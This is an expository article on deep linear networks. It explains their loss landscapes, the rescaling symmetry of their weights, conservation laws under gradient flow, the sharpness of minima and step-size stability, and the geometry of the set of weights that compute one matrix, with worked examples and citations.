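# Local minima and rescaling symmetry in deep linear networks

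## What a deep linear network is and what a local minimum means in it

A deep linear network is a neural network whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. Each layer of an ordinary neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function. Without the nonlinear functions, a single matrix could compute the same output as all the layers together, but the extra layers still change how the network trains. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the data. Because the loss depends on a product of several weight matrices, it has saddles, flat valleys and, in some settings, dead ends where training can stop short of the best fit.

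Laurent and von Brecht (2018), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, write that deep linear networks have "few direct applications" and treat them as toy models. Researchers study them because they pose a puzzle of practical networks in a form simple enough for proofs. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The puzzle is that this usually works, although finding the best weights is intractable in the worst case even for a nonlinear network of three nodes, as Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021) recall in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*.

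Deep linear networks resemble practical networks in other ways too. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that a deep linear network is linear in its input but highly nonlinear in its weights, and that its training shows sharp transitions and depends strongly on the starting weights. *Position* (2025) uses this resemblance to diagnose what causes phenomena seen in large networks. If a phenomenon also appears in a layered linear model, then layering alone can produce it, without nonlinear functions or peculiar data.

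### The network and its loss

The network has L layers, with L at least 2. Layer k multiplies its input by a matrix W_k with d_k rows and d_(k−1) columns, where d_k is the width of layer k. The network therefore takes a list x of d_0 numbers and returns W_L ... W_1 x, a list of d_L numbers. Layers 1 to L−1 are the hidden layers. The product A = W_L ... W_1 is the end-to-end matrix, and the network's output depends on the weights only through A.

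The training loss therefore has two descriptions. As a function of the end-to-end matrix it is the outer loss f(A). For squared error, with the training inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the desired outputs as the columns of Y, the outer loss is f(A) = ‖AX − Y‖², the sum of all squared differences. As a function of the weights it is the training objective

F(W_1, ..., W_L) = f(W_L ... W_1).

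Laurent and von Brecht compare the problem of minimizing f over all matrices A with that of minimizing F over all weights. Gradient descent on a deep linear network works on F, but f is usually easier to understand.

It is easier because f is usually convex. A function is convex if its value at any point between two others never exceeds the corresponding weighted average of their values, and every local minimum of a convex function is global. F is not convex, even when f is. Take weights whose end-to-end matrix A has a lower loss than the zero matrix, and flip the sign of every entry in W_1 and W_2. The minus signs cancel, so the product is still A and the loss is still f(A). Halfway between the two settings, W_1 and W_2 are both zero, so the loss is f(0), which is higher than at either end. *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) starts with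 the smallest case, which has two single-number weights v and w and the loss ½(1 − vw)². There (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss 0, and the point (0, 0) between them has loss ½.

### Wide and bottleneck networks

The widths determine whether F can reach everything that f can. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. A product never has a higher rank than any of its factors, so the rank of A is at most the smallest of the widths d_0, ..., d_L, and A can be any matrix of its size within that limit.

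In a wide network, every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, so the network can produce every end-to-end matrix. A bottleneck network has a hidden layer narrower than both. For example, with 10 inputs and 3 outputs, a network with hidden layers of widths 5 and 4 is wide. A network with a single hidden layer of width 2 is a bottleneck network and can produce only matrices of rank 2 or less. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) calls the two kinds "filling" and "non-filling".

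A bottleneck makes the set of attainable matrices non-convex. For example, the 2-by-2 matrices with diagonals (1, 0) and (0, 1) and zeros elsewhere both have rank 1, but their average has rank 2. A convex f restricted to a non-convex set can have local minima that it does not have on the full space. A bottleneck can also raise the lowest attainable loss. With squared error and training inputs that span the whole input space, f has exactly one minimizer, the least-squares solution. Lejay and colleagues note that the network can attain it only if the solution's rank is no larger than the smallest width. Otherwise the best attainable matrix has an extra loss proportional to the squared distance between its predictions on the training inputs and the least-squares predictions.

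Huang and Deng (2026) overlook this distinction in their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. They write that deep linear networks lack suboptimal local minima only with squared loss, and not with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Squared loss is special for bottleneck networks, but the restriction is wrong for wide networks, because Laurent and von Brecht's theorem covers every differentiable convex loss, including cross-entropy.

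### Critical points, minima and saddles

The terms that describe the shape of a loss come from calculus. Achour and colleagues use the same definitions of minima and saddles. The examples are ordinary functions of one, two or three variables.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the list of first derivatives, one for each variable | x² + 3y has the gradient (2x, 3) |
| Hessian | the matrix of second derivatives | x² − y² has a Hessian with 2 and −2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere |
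| Critical point | a point where the gradient is zero | x = 0 for x³ |
| Global minimum | a point such that no other point has a lower value | x = 0 for x² |
| Local minimum | a point such that no point within some small distance has a lower value | x = 1 for x³ − 3x, with value −2; lower values occur only below x = −2 |
| Saddle | a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum | (0, 0) for xy |
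| Strict saddle | a saddle where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so the function curves downwards in some direction | (0, 0) for x² − y² |
| Non-strict saddle | a saddle where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, so second derivatives reveal no way down | (0, 0, 0) for xyz |
| Isolated minimum | a minimum with no other minimum of the same value close by | (0, 0) for x² + y² |
| Non-isolated minimum | a minimum with others of the same value arbitrarily close | every point (0, y) for x², taken as a function of x and y |

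A local minimum need not lie strictly below its surroundings. Every point on the floor of a level valley counts as one. A local minimum of F is *spurious* if its loss is higher than the lowest value that the network can attain. (For a bottleneck network that lowest value may itself lie above the minimum of f.)

Trager and colleagues use "spurious" differently. They call a critical point of F spurious if it arises from the way the weights parametrize the matrices and does not correspond to a critical point of f on the set of attainable matrices. Under a smooth convex loss, a local minimum that is spurious in the sense used here is never spurious in theirs.

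For a differentiable f, Laurent and von Brecht give the gradient of F one layer at a time. The part that belongs to W_k is

(W_L ... W_(k+1))ᵀ ∇f(A) (W_(k−1) ... W_1)ᵀ,

where ∇f(A) is the gradient of f at the end-to-end matrix and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. For the last layer the left factor drops out, and for the first layer the right one does. If ∇f(A) is zero, then every part is zero. But the parts can also vanish when ∇f(A) is not zero, because the matrices on either side can cancel it.

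All-zero weights are the simplest example. They are a critical point of F for every differentiable f, even when f has a nonzero gradient at the zero matrix. In that case the point is a saddle, and its type depends on depth. With two layers, the product of the weight matrices changes like xy near the origin, and the saddle is strict. With three or more layers, the product changes like xyz or a longer product, so the Hessian is zero and the saddle is non-strict.

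The difference affects training. Achour and colleagues trained five-layer linear networks with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, starting near either strict or non-strict saddles. Adam left strict saddles quickly, but near non-strict saddles the loss often plateaued for many epochs (passes through the data). Someone watching only the loss could have mistaken the plateau for the end of training.

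### Rescaling symmetry

Multiply every entry of W_1 by a nonzero number c and divide every entry of W_2 by c. The product W_2 W_1 does not change, and so neither does the loss. The same works for any two neighbouring layers, and c can be far more than a number. Let G be an invertible matrix with d_k rows and columns, that is, one with an inverse G⁻¹ for which G⁻¹G is the identity matrix. Replace W_k by GW_k and W_(k+1) by W_(k+1)G⁻¹. Then

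(W_(k+1)G⁻¹)(GW_k) = W_(k+1)W_k.

This is the rescaling symmetry. An example with 2-by-2 matrices shows the cancellation. Start from

```
W_2 = [ 1  0 ]     W_1 = [ 1  2 ]     W_2 W_1 = [ 1  2 ]
      [ 3  1 ]           [ 0  1 ]               [ 3  7 ]
```

and choose

```
G = [ 2  1 ]       G⁻¹ = [  1  -1 ]
    [ 1  1 ]             [ -1   2 ]
```

The new layers are

```
W_2 G⁻¹ = [ 1  -1 ]     G W_1 = [ 2  5 ]
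          [ 2  -1 ]             [ 1  3 ]
```

The top left entry of their product is 1·2 − 1·1 = 1 and the bottom right entry is 2·5 − 1·3 = 7. The other two are 2 and 3, as before. The network therefore computes the same function, even though every row of both layers has changed.

Each hidden layer has its own G, chosen independently of the others. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) combines these transformations in one formula, where W_k becomes G_k W_k G_(k−1)⁻¹. G is the identity matrix at the input and output because there is no neighbouring layer to cancel the change.

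The symmetry holds for every loss f, whether or not f is convex or smooth, because f depends only on the product A. It can fail when the loss depends on more than A. For example, weight decay adds a multiple of the squared size of every weight matrix to the loss, and doubling one layer and halving the next usually changes this penalty.

Nonlinear functions between the layers also remove most of the network's symmetry. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a layer with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, still permits positive rescalings of single hidden units and reorderings of the units, but not a general G. The attention mechanism in transformers, the architecture of today's language models, does have the full symmetry. It multiplies a "query" matrix by a transposed "key" matrix with no nonlinear function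 in between, so an invertible G cancels as it does in a deep linear network.

No local minimum of F is isolated. Replacing (W_(k+1), W_k) with (W_(k+1)G⁻¹, GW_k) is a continuous, reversible change that leaves F unchanged, so it maps local minima to local minima and saddles to saddles. When G is close to the identity, the new weights are close to the old ones, so a local minimum with any nonzero weight has others of equal loss arbitrarily close to it. If a local minimum has all weights zero, rescaling does not move it, but small changes to a single layer keep the product at zero and so give nearby minima of equal loss. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, use the changes of basis G to prove that the optimal solutions under squared error are not isolated. Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, observe that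 a redundant parametrization of this kind can produce non-isolated minima even where the minima of f are isolated.

As a result, the standard second-derivative test cannot confirm a minimum of a deep linear network. Under this test, a critical point is a local minimum if every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive. Rebjock and Boumal note that this condition cannot hold at a non-isolated minimum. A zero eigenvalue alone neither proves nor rules out a minimum. Wendin and Altafini give the example of x⁴/4, whose second derivative is zero at its global minimum.

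### Equal loss and lowest loss

The rescaling symmetry implies that weights of equal loss come in continuous families. It does not determine whether the loss on a family of local minima is the lowest attainable, so it does not by itself explain why deep linear networks train well. Accounts of the subject often mention the continuous families of minima and the absence of bad minima together, but these are separate facts.

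A one-variable example shows that a loss can have rescaling symmetry and still have bad local minima. Let f(a) = 3a⁴ − 4a³ − 12a² + 32. This function has its global minimum at a = 2, with value 0, and a second local minimum at a = −1, with value 27. Replacing a by a product of two weights gives the loss F(v, w) = f(vw). Every pair with vw = −1, such as (1, −1), (2, −½) or (100, −0.01), is then a local minimum of F with loss 27. Multiplying v by any nonzero number and dividing w by the same number leaves F unchanged, so the one bad minimum of f becomes a curve of bad minima of F.

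Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022), in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, show by continuity that, in general, if A is a local minimum of f, then every choice of weights that produces A is a local minimum of F. Adding layers therefore does not remove bad local minima of the outer loss f.

A convex f has no bad minima, but the product might still create some. At a local minimum of F, no matrix produced by small changes in the weights has a lower loss. If those matrices include every matrix close to A that the network can attain, then A is a local minimum of f among the attainable matrices. If they leave some out, one of the missing matrices may have a lower loss. Levin and colleagues prove that wherever a parametrization misses part of the neighbourhood, some smooth loss has a local minimum in the weights that is not one in the matrices. This may not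 happen for a particular f, and it never happens for a wide network with a differentiable convex f. Laurent and von Brecht also constructed a convex f, not differentiable everywhere, for which a wide two-layer network does have a spurious local minimum, even though every rescaling is still available.

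## Two weights multiplied together

The smallest deep linear network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, so its weights are two single numbers, v in the first layer and w in the second. With one training example, whose input and desired output are both 1, the outer loss is the parabola f(a) = ½(1 − a)² and the training objective is the one from the previous section,

F(v, w) = ½(1 − vw)².

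The parabola has one minimum, at a = 1, while F has infinitely many. The minima of F differ in curvature, which affects where gradient descent can stop.

### Critical points and curvature

The error is r = 1 − vw, and the gradient of F is (−wr, −vr). The gradient is zero only when r = 0 or when v and w are both zero, so the critical points are the hyperbola vw = 1 and the origin. The loss is 0 on the hyperbola, so every point there is a global minimum.

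The Hessian is

```
[ w²         2vw − 1 ]
[ 2vw − 1    v²      ]
```

The Hessian at the origin has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are +1 and −1. Along (1, 1), the eigenvector for −1, the loss is ½(1 − t²)², which falls as t increases from 0 to 1. Along (1, −1), the eigenvector for +1, the loss is ½(1 + t²)², which rises as t moves away from 0. The origin is therefore a strict saddle, and F has no spurious local minimum.

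The hyperbola has two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Lejay and colleagues find that the loss is exactly ½ on both axes, higher wherever v and w have opposite signs, and lower only where vw lies between 0 and 2. Any path from one branch to the other has to cross an axis, so the loss along it reaches at least ½.

On the hyperbola, where vw = 1, the Hessian becomes

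```
[ w²   1  ]
[ 1    v² ]
```

The Hessian at a minimum has eigenvalues v² + w², in the direction (w, v), and 0, in the direction (v, −w). The zero eigenvalue comes from the rescaling symmetry. Replacing (v, w) by (cv, w/c) keeps the loss constant, and as c increases from 1, the weights initially move in the direction (v, −w). Since the loss is constant along this curve of minima, it has no curvature in that direction. At (2, ½), for example, the second derivative of the loss is 0 in the direction (2, −½) and 4.25 in the direction (½, 2).

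### The starting point selects the minimum

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The weights then move continuously, with a velocity equal to minus the gradient:

dv/dt = wr,  dw/dt = vr.

The rate of change of v² − w² is 2v·wr − 2w·vr = 0, so training with infinitesimal steps never changes v² − w². This conservation law also follows from the rescaling symmetry. The loss does not change along (v, −w), so its gradient is perpendicular to that direction everywhere. Since (v, −w) is also the direction in which v² − w² grows fastest, an infinitesimal step along the gradient leaves v² − w² unchanged.

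Call the constant c. Each path stays on the curve v² − w² = c, and the end point must also satisfy vw = 1. Wendin and Altafini solve the two equations and get

v² = ½(c + √(c² + 4)).

Training that starts at (2, 0) has c = 4, so it ends with v² = 2 + √5, near the point (2.058, 0.486). The identity (v² + w²)² = (v² − w²)² + 4(vw)² gives v² + w² = √20 there, or about 4.47. Training that starts at (0.1, 0) has c = 0.01 and ends near (1.003, 0.998), where the two weights are almost equal.

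The sign of v + w determines which branch training reaches. The sum changes at rate r(v + w), so it never changes sign. Training ends on the positive branch if v + w starts above zero and on the negative branch if it starts below zero. On the line w = −v, the weights converge to the saddle at the origin. That line has no area, so a random start almost surely misses it.

Wendin and Altafini also show that the loss F falls at the rate 2(v² + w²)F. Since v² + w² is always at least |c|, an unbalanced start guarantees fast training. From (2, 0), the loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−8t). Near the origin, both weights are small, so the loss falls slowly.

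### The conservation law for matrices

For a deep linear network of any size, gradient flow keeps the matrix

W_k W_kᵀ − W_(k+1)ᵀ W_(k+1)

constant for every hidden layer k. With two single weights this is v² − w². The proof uses the layer-by-layer gradient from the previous section. Multiply the part that belongs to W_k by W_kᵀ on the right, and the part that belongs to W_(k+1) by W_(k+1)ᵀ on the left. Both products equal

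(W_L ... W_(k+1))ᵀ ∇f(A) (W_k ... W_1)ᵀ,

so the changes in the two terms cancel. Nothing in the argument depends on the form of f, and the law holds for every differentiable outer loss.

Each diagonal entry is the sum of squares of the weights into one hidden unit minus the sum of squares of the weights out of it. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves that gradient flow preserves this difference at every hidden unit of a fully connected network. Adding up the differences across a layer shows that the difference between the sums of squares of neighbouring weight matrices also stays constant.

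The matrix is symmetric, so a hidden layer of width d contributes d(d + 1)/2 conserved numbers. Wendin and Altafini count 84 of them in a five-layer network with 198 weights. The numbers are not always independent. A network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of more than three units has more conserved numbers than weights. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) gives a constructive procedure for counting a network's conservation laws.

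Real training takes finite steps, and these break the law. One step of size η replaces v by v + ηwr and w by w + ηvr. The terms of first order in η cancel, as they do under gradient flow, but the second-order terms remain:

new (v² − w²) = old (v² − w²) · (1 − η²r²).

Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, derives the same rule for any differentiable loss l(vw), with the derivative of l in place of r. As long as η|r| stays below √2, every step with a nonzero error brings the squares of the weights closer together. With η = 0.1 and a start at (2, 0), v² − w² drops only from 4 to about 3.94 during training, which ends near (2.044, 0.489) instead of (2.058, 0.486).

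For matrices, one step changes the imbalance by η²(G_k G_kᵀ − G_(k+1)ᵀ G_(k+1)), where G_k is the gradient with respect to W_k. This change is again second order in η, but it does not always reduce the imbalance. One example is a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, where W_1 is the row (2, 0) and W_2 is the column (1, 0). The target matrix M has rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), and the loss is ½‖A − M‖², where A = W_2 W_1. One step changes W_1 to (2, η) and leaves W_2 unchanged, so the imbalance grows from 3 to 3 + η².

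In a wide linear network with squared error and inputs that span the input space, all the minima have the same end-to-end matrix, so the network makes the same predictions whichever minimum it reaches from its starting weights. In nonlinear networks, the minimum reached can affect predictions a great deal. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image classifier with small steps from starting weights of different scales. Every run fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, yet accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs left the spread almost unchanged. Larger steps together with weight decay reduced it to 0.3 percentage points.

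### Sharp and flat minima

The sharpness of a minimum is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there. On the hyperbola it is v² + w², which has no upper limit. It is 2 at (1, 1), about 4.47 at the end of the path from (2, 0), and about 100 at (10, 0.1).

The rescaling symmetry preserves the loss but not distances between weights, so minima of equal loss can differ in sharpness. Adding 0.01 to w at (1, 1) changes the product by 0.01. The same addition at (10, 0.1) changes the product by 0.1, which raises the loss a hundred times as much. Gradient descent is sensitive to this difference because it updates the individual weights, not their product.

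Near a minimum with sharpness S, the loss in the steepest direction is about ½Sx², where x is the displacement from the minimum. A gradient step of size η turns x into (1 − ηS)x. If S is below 2/η, the factor lies between −1 and 1, so the weights move closer to the minimum. If S is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. For an exactly quadratic loss, 2/η is the boundary between converging and diverging (*A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, 2026). F is only approximately quadratic, but the approximation improves as the weights approach a minimum, so they can't settle at one with sharpness above 2/η unless some step lands on it exactly. Liang and Montúfar (2025) prove in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* that the starts leading to such a step have measure zero, so a random start has probability zero of being one.

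With η = 0.1, the sharpness limit is 20. The minimum at (5, 0.2) has a sharpness of 25.04, so gradient descent cannot settle there even if it starts nearby. From (5, 0.21), the product vw starts at 1.05 and goes to 0.92, 1.11 and 0.83, with the error growing by about half at each step. The loss rises from 0.00125 to about 8.4 at the twelfth step before falling sharply, and training converges near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is about 12.8.

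The weights recover because gradient descent does not conserve v² − w². Each step multiplies this difference by 1 − η²r², so large errors reduce it most. In this run it falls from 24.96 to 12.67, which carries the weights to a part of the hyperbola where the step size is small enough. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that this outcome is typical. For the loss ½(1 − vw)², gradient descent converges from almost every start to a minimum with v² + w² ≤ 2/η, provided that η is at most ⅓ and at most 4/(v² + w² + 4), where v and w in the second limit are the starting values. The final minimum can be much flatter than this bound requires. In one of the paper's experiments, v and w were vectors of ten numbers with starting lengths of 18 and 0.09, and the distance between them fell from about 18 to 0.015.

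The loss can rise during such a run, but the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights falls steadily. With two weights, this sharpness is √((v² − w²)² + 4), so it decreases whenever the size of v² − w² does. Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023) prove in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* that it never increases for a product of any number of single weights, for a large set of starting points and step sizes.

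The preference for flatter minima breaks down when the steps are too large. Liang and Montúfar give the exact critical step size for F. It is the smaller of 1 and

8 / (s + √(s² + 16(1 − vw))),

where s = v² + w² and all values are those at the start. From (2, 0) it is about 0.83. Below the critical size almost every start converges to a global minimum, and above it almost none does. Close to it the outcome is unpredictable: arbitrarily small changes to the start can lead to a minimum of any sharpness on the hyperbola, or to the saddle.

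The 1 in this formula is the stability limit of the flattest minima, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose sharpness is 2. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works out what happens when η exceeds this limit and the two weights start equal. For η between 1 and about 1.24, the weights end up alternating between two values on either side of the minimum. As η grows further, the cycle doubles to four values, then eight, and becomes chaotic after about 1.30. When η exceeds 2, most starts diverge.

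The sharpness of practical networks stays close to the limit 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that, at all reasonable step sizes, the sharpness of standard image classifiers rises during training until it reaches 2/η. In the two-weight network with squared error, sharpness instead drops quickly below the limit, often by a wide margin, as in the run that ended at 12.8. Gan traces the difference to the higher derivatives of the loss. If 3(l‴)² − l⁗l″ is positive at the minimum of l, then gradient descent on l(vw) that starts slightly above the limit can end just below it. Binary cross-entropy, a common classification loss, satisfies this condition, but squared error does not, because its l‴ and l⁗ are both zero.

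For larger linear networks, the sharpness was for some years known only at special minima. Mulayoff and Michaeli found it at the flattest ones in 2020 and considered the general case intractable. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, solved it for wide networks with squared error. Their result, for the loss ½‖A − M‖², is as follows. Let P_k be the product of the layers after layer k and Q_k the product of the layers before it. The sharpness at a global minimum is the largest eigenvalue of the linear map that sends a matrix Z to

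P_1P_1ᵀ Z Q_1ᵀQ_1 + ... + P_LP_Lᵀ Z Q_LᵀQ_L.

With two layers, the sharpness at a minimum simplifies to σ(W_1)² + σ(W_2)², where σ is a matrix's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If the weights are single numbers v and w, this is v² + w². With L layers whose matrices multiply to M, the smallest possible sharpness at a minimum is L·σ(M)^(2 − 2/L).

With two weights, the flattest minima are the balanced ones, where v² = w². Kamber and Parhi show that with matrices, a flattest minimum need not be balanced. For example, if M is diagonal with entries 11, 2 and 1, diagonal layers with entries (√11, 3, 1) and (√11, ⅔, 1) give a sharpness of 22, the lowest possible, although their second entries are far from equal. The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, which depends only on the largest singular value of each layer, so imbalance in the smaller singular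 values does not affect it.

They also tested the 2/η limit on a three-layer factorization of a random 10-by-20 matrix. They started gradient descent about 10⁻¹² away from a minimum, along its sharpest direction. When the steps were small enough to satisfy the limit, gradient descent converged. With larger steps, it moved away from the minimum and the loss rose sharply. It then settled at another minimum unless the steps were very large.

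### A third weight

With two hidden layers of one unit each, the objective becomes F(u, v, w) = ½(1 − uvw)². Its gradient is −(1 − uvw)(vw, uw, uv). The critical points are therefore the surface uvw = 1, where the loss is 0, and the three coordinate axes, where at least two weights are zero and the loss is ½.

The minima now form a surface because there are two independent rescalings, one for each hidden layer, so the Hessian at each minimum has two zero eigenvalues. The third eigenvalue is the sharpness, v²w² + u²w² + u²v², which equals 3 at (1, 1, 1). Gradient flow preserves both u² − v² and v² − w², and these two values, together with the final signs of the weights, determine which minimum it reaches.

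The third weight makes a difference on the axes. At (a, 0, 0) the only nonzero entries of the Hessian are the two that pair v with w, both equal to −a. The eigenvalues are a, −a and 0, so for any nonzero a one of them is negative and the point is a strict saddle. With the first weight held near a, the other two behave like the pair in the two-weight network. The downward curvature weakens as a shrinks. At the origin the entire Hessian is zero, and the origin is the non-strict saddle described in the previous section. The loss along (t, t, t) is ½(1 − t³)², so the descent appears only in the third derivatives.

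With three weights, the missing curvature at the origin makes training from small weights much slower. If all weights begin at the same small value z, gradient flow increases them at a rate of about z with two weights and about z² with three. Growing from 0.01 to order 1 therefore takes a time of roughly ln 100, or 4.6, with two weights and roughly 100 with three.

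## All the weights that compute one matrix

The factorization set of a matrix B is the set of all weights with W_L ... W_1 = B. If B is the only end-to-end matrix with the lowest attainable loss, its factorization set is the set of global minima. Several matrices can tie for the lowest loss, for example under squared error when the training inputs do not span the input space. The set of global minima is then the union of their factorization sets. For two scalar weights v and w and B = 1, the factorization set is the hyperbola vw = 1. When the weights are matrices, the set can have many dimensions, consist of many separate pieces, or cross itself. Which of these happens depends only on the widths and the rank of B.

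### Counting dimensions

The dimension of a set is the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving it. Let r be the smallest of the widths d_0, ..., d_L, which is also the highest rank that the end-to-end matrix can have. If B has rank r, its factorization set has dimension

(number of weights) − r(d_0 + d_L − r).

The subtracted term is how many numbers it takes to specify a matrix of rank r. Such a matrix has r linearly independent rows with d_0 entries each, and each of the other d_L − r rows is a linear combination of these, with r coefficients. That makes rd_0 + r(d_L − r) = r(d_0 + d_L − r) numbers, so fixing the product at B puts that many conditions on the weights. The formula is right only if none of these conditions is redundant. Trager and colleagues prove that none is by showing that small changes to the weights can move the product, to first order,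 in every direction that keeps its rank at r.

| Widths | r | Weights | Conditions | Dimension | Connected pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1-2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2-2-2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2-3-2 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 2-2-2-2 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

We can check two of these dimensions directly. With widths 2-1-2, W_1 is a row and W_2 is a column. If B has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), then W_1 must be c(3, 1) for some nonzero number c, and W_2 must be the column (1, 2) divided by c. The set of weights therefore has dimension one. With widths 2-2-2 and an invertible B, W_1 can be any invertible 2×2 matrix, which determines W_2 = BW_1⁻¹. The set then has dimension four because W_1 has four entries.

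The same argument works at any depth if every layer is square. In *The Geometry of the Set of Equivalent Linear Neural Networks*, Shewchuk and Bhattacharya (2024) choose all layers but one freely among the invertible d-by-d matrices, which determines the last layer. The set of weights that compute one matrix therefore has dimension d²(L − 1), where L is the number of layers. In *The Continuum Limit of the Deep Linear Network*, Pfaff and Uhlenbeck (2026) note that the L layers use L·d² weights to describe d² values. They call the rescaling symmetry a gauge group, a term from physics for transformations that change the description of a system but not the system itself.

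When B has rank r, the factorization set is also smooth: near each point, it looks like a slightly bent piece of flat space, with no corners or crossings. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove this for all widths in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map* (2024). Only the rank of B matters here, although Shewchuk and Bhattacharya write that the set is usually not smooth if some layer is not square or B lacks full rank. For example, a 2-3-2 network has no square layer, but its factorization set for an invertible B is smooth.

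### Connected pieces

Two points in the factorization set belong to the same connected piece if a continuous path inside the set joins them. Trager and colleagues prove that if B has rank r, the set has 2^b pieces, where b is the number of hidden layers of width r. If B has lower rank, the set has only one piece.

The 2-2-2 network with an invertible B has b = 1, and the sign of det W_1 separates its two pieces. Since det W_2 · det W_1 = det B, det W_1 is never zero on the set, so it cannot change sign along a continuous path. Both signs occur, because negating all the weights into and out of one hidden unit flips the sign of det W_1 but preserves the product W_2W_1. This gives at least two pieces. There are no more than two, because a continuous path of invertible matrices joins any two invertible matrices whose determinants have the same sign, and setting W_2 = BW_1⁻¹ along that path keeps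 the product equal to B.

For rectangular layers, the sign is that of the determinant of G, the matrix of the rescaling symmetry. Take a hidden layer of width r, and let Q be the product of the weight matrices before it and P the product of those after it. Both must have rank r because their product B does. For any other factorization of B, with products P′ and Q′, exactly one invertible G satisfies Q′ = GQ and P′ = PG⁻¹. The determinant of G again cannot change sign along a path. Each hidden layer of width r contributes one such sign, so b such layers give 2^b combinations. In the 2-1-2 example, the sign is that of c. A network of 11 square layers has ten such signs, so the weights that compute B form 1,024 pieces.

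A hidden layer wider than r contributes no sign because it leaves room to turn around. For widths 2-3-2 and B equal to the identity matrix, the weights

```
W_2 = [ cos t   0   sin t ]     W_1 = [ cos t   0 ]
      [   0     1     0   ]           [   0     1 ]
                                      [ sin t   0 ]
```

have the product B for every angle t. As t goes from 0 to 180 degrees, the weights of the first hidden unit change from 1 to −1 while the third unit temporarily carries the signal. With only two hidden units this path does not exist.

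If B has lower rank, det W_1 can pass through zero. For example, if B is the 2-by-2 diagonal matrix with diagonal (1, 0), then W_2 = B and the diagonal matrix W_1 with diagonal (1, s) multiply to B for every s. Moving s from 1 to −1 flips the sign of det W_1 without changing the product.

A wide network with at least one spare unit in every hidden layer therefore has a connected factorization set for every B. In a bottleneck network, whose narrowest hidden layer has width r, the factorization set is disconnected whenever B has rank r. Trager and colleagues relate their count to mode connectivity, the study of whether low-loss paths join the results of separate training runs.

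Separate pieces do not make training harder by themselves. Negating the weights of one unit in a layer of width r maps one piece onto another without changing any distances, so the pieces are mirror images and none is better than the rest. The barrier between them can also be very low. In the 2-2-2 network, a path from one piece to the other must pass through weights with det W_1 = 0, where the end-to-end matrix is singular. The distance from B to the nearest singular matrix is σ, the smallest singular value of B. With the loss ½‖A − B‖², the lowest barrier is ½σ². This is ½ when σ = 1, as for two single weights, but only 0.00005 when σ = 0.01.

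### Where the symmetry falls short

The orbit of a weight setting consists of every setting that the rescaling symmetry can turn it into. If B is invertible and the layers are square, the whole factorization set is one orbit. To turn a factorization W into another factorization W′, we can use G_1 = W_1′W_1⁻¹ to turn W_1 into W_1′, then G_2 = W_2′G_1W_2⁻¹ to turn W_2 into W_2′, and so on through the hidden layers. The last layers then match too, because both products equal B.

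This argument needs the inverses, and in general the factorization set is larger than one orbit. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner, 2026) also mentions this possibility. Rescaling cannot change the rank of any layer, because G is invertible. For example, take widths 2-2-1 and B = (1, 0). The row W_2 = (1, 0) gives the right product with either W_1 = I or W_1 = diag(1, 0). These two choices of W_1 have ranks 2 and 1, so the factorizations lie on different orbits, even though B has full rank and the set is smooth.

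If B has lower rank, the set can also cross itself. The standard small example is the 2-2-2 network with B = 0. Here W_2W_1 = 0, so W_2 sends every column of W_1 to zero, which is possible only if the ranks of W_1 and W_2 add up to at most 2.

| Rank of W_2 | Rank of W_1 | Dimension | What blocks the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | both layers block everything |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | one input direction reaches the hidden layer, and W_2 blocks it |
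| 1 | 0 | 3 | nothing reaches the hidden layer |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | both input directions reach the hidden layer, and W_2 blocks them |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | nothing reaches the hidden layer, though W_2 would let everything through |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | one direction reaches the hidden layer, but W_2 lets only a different one through |

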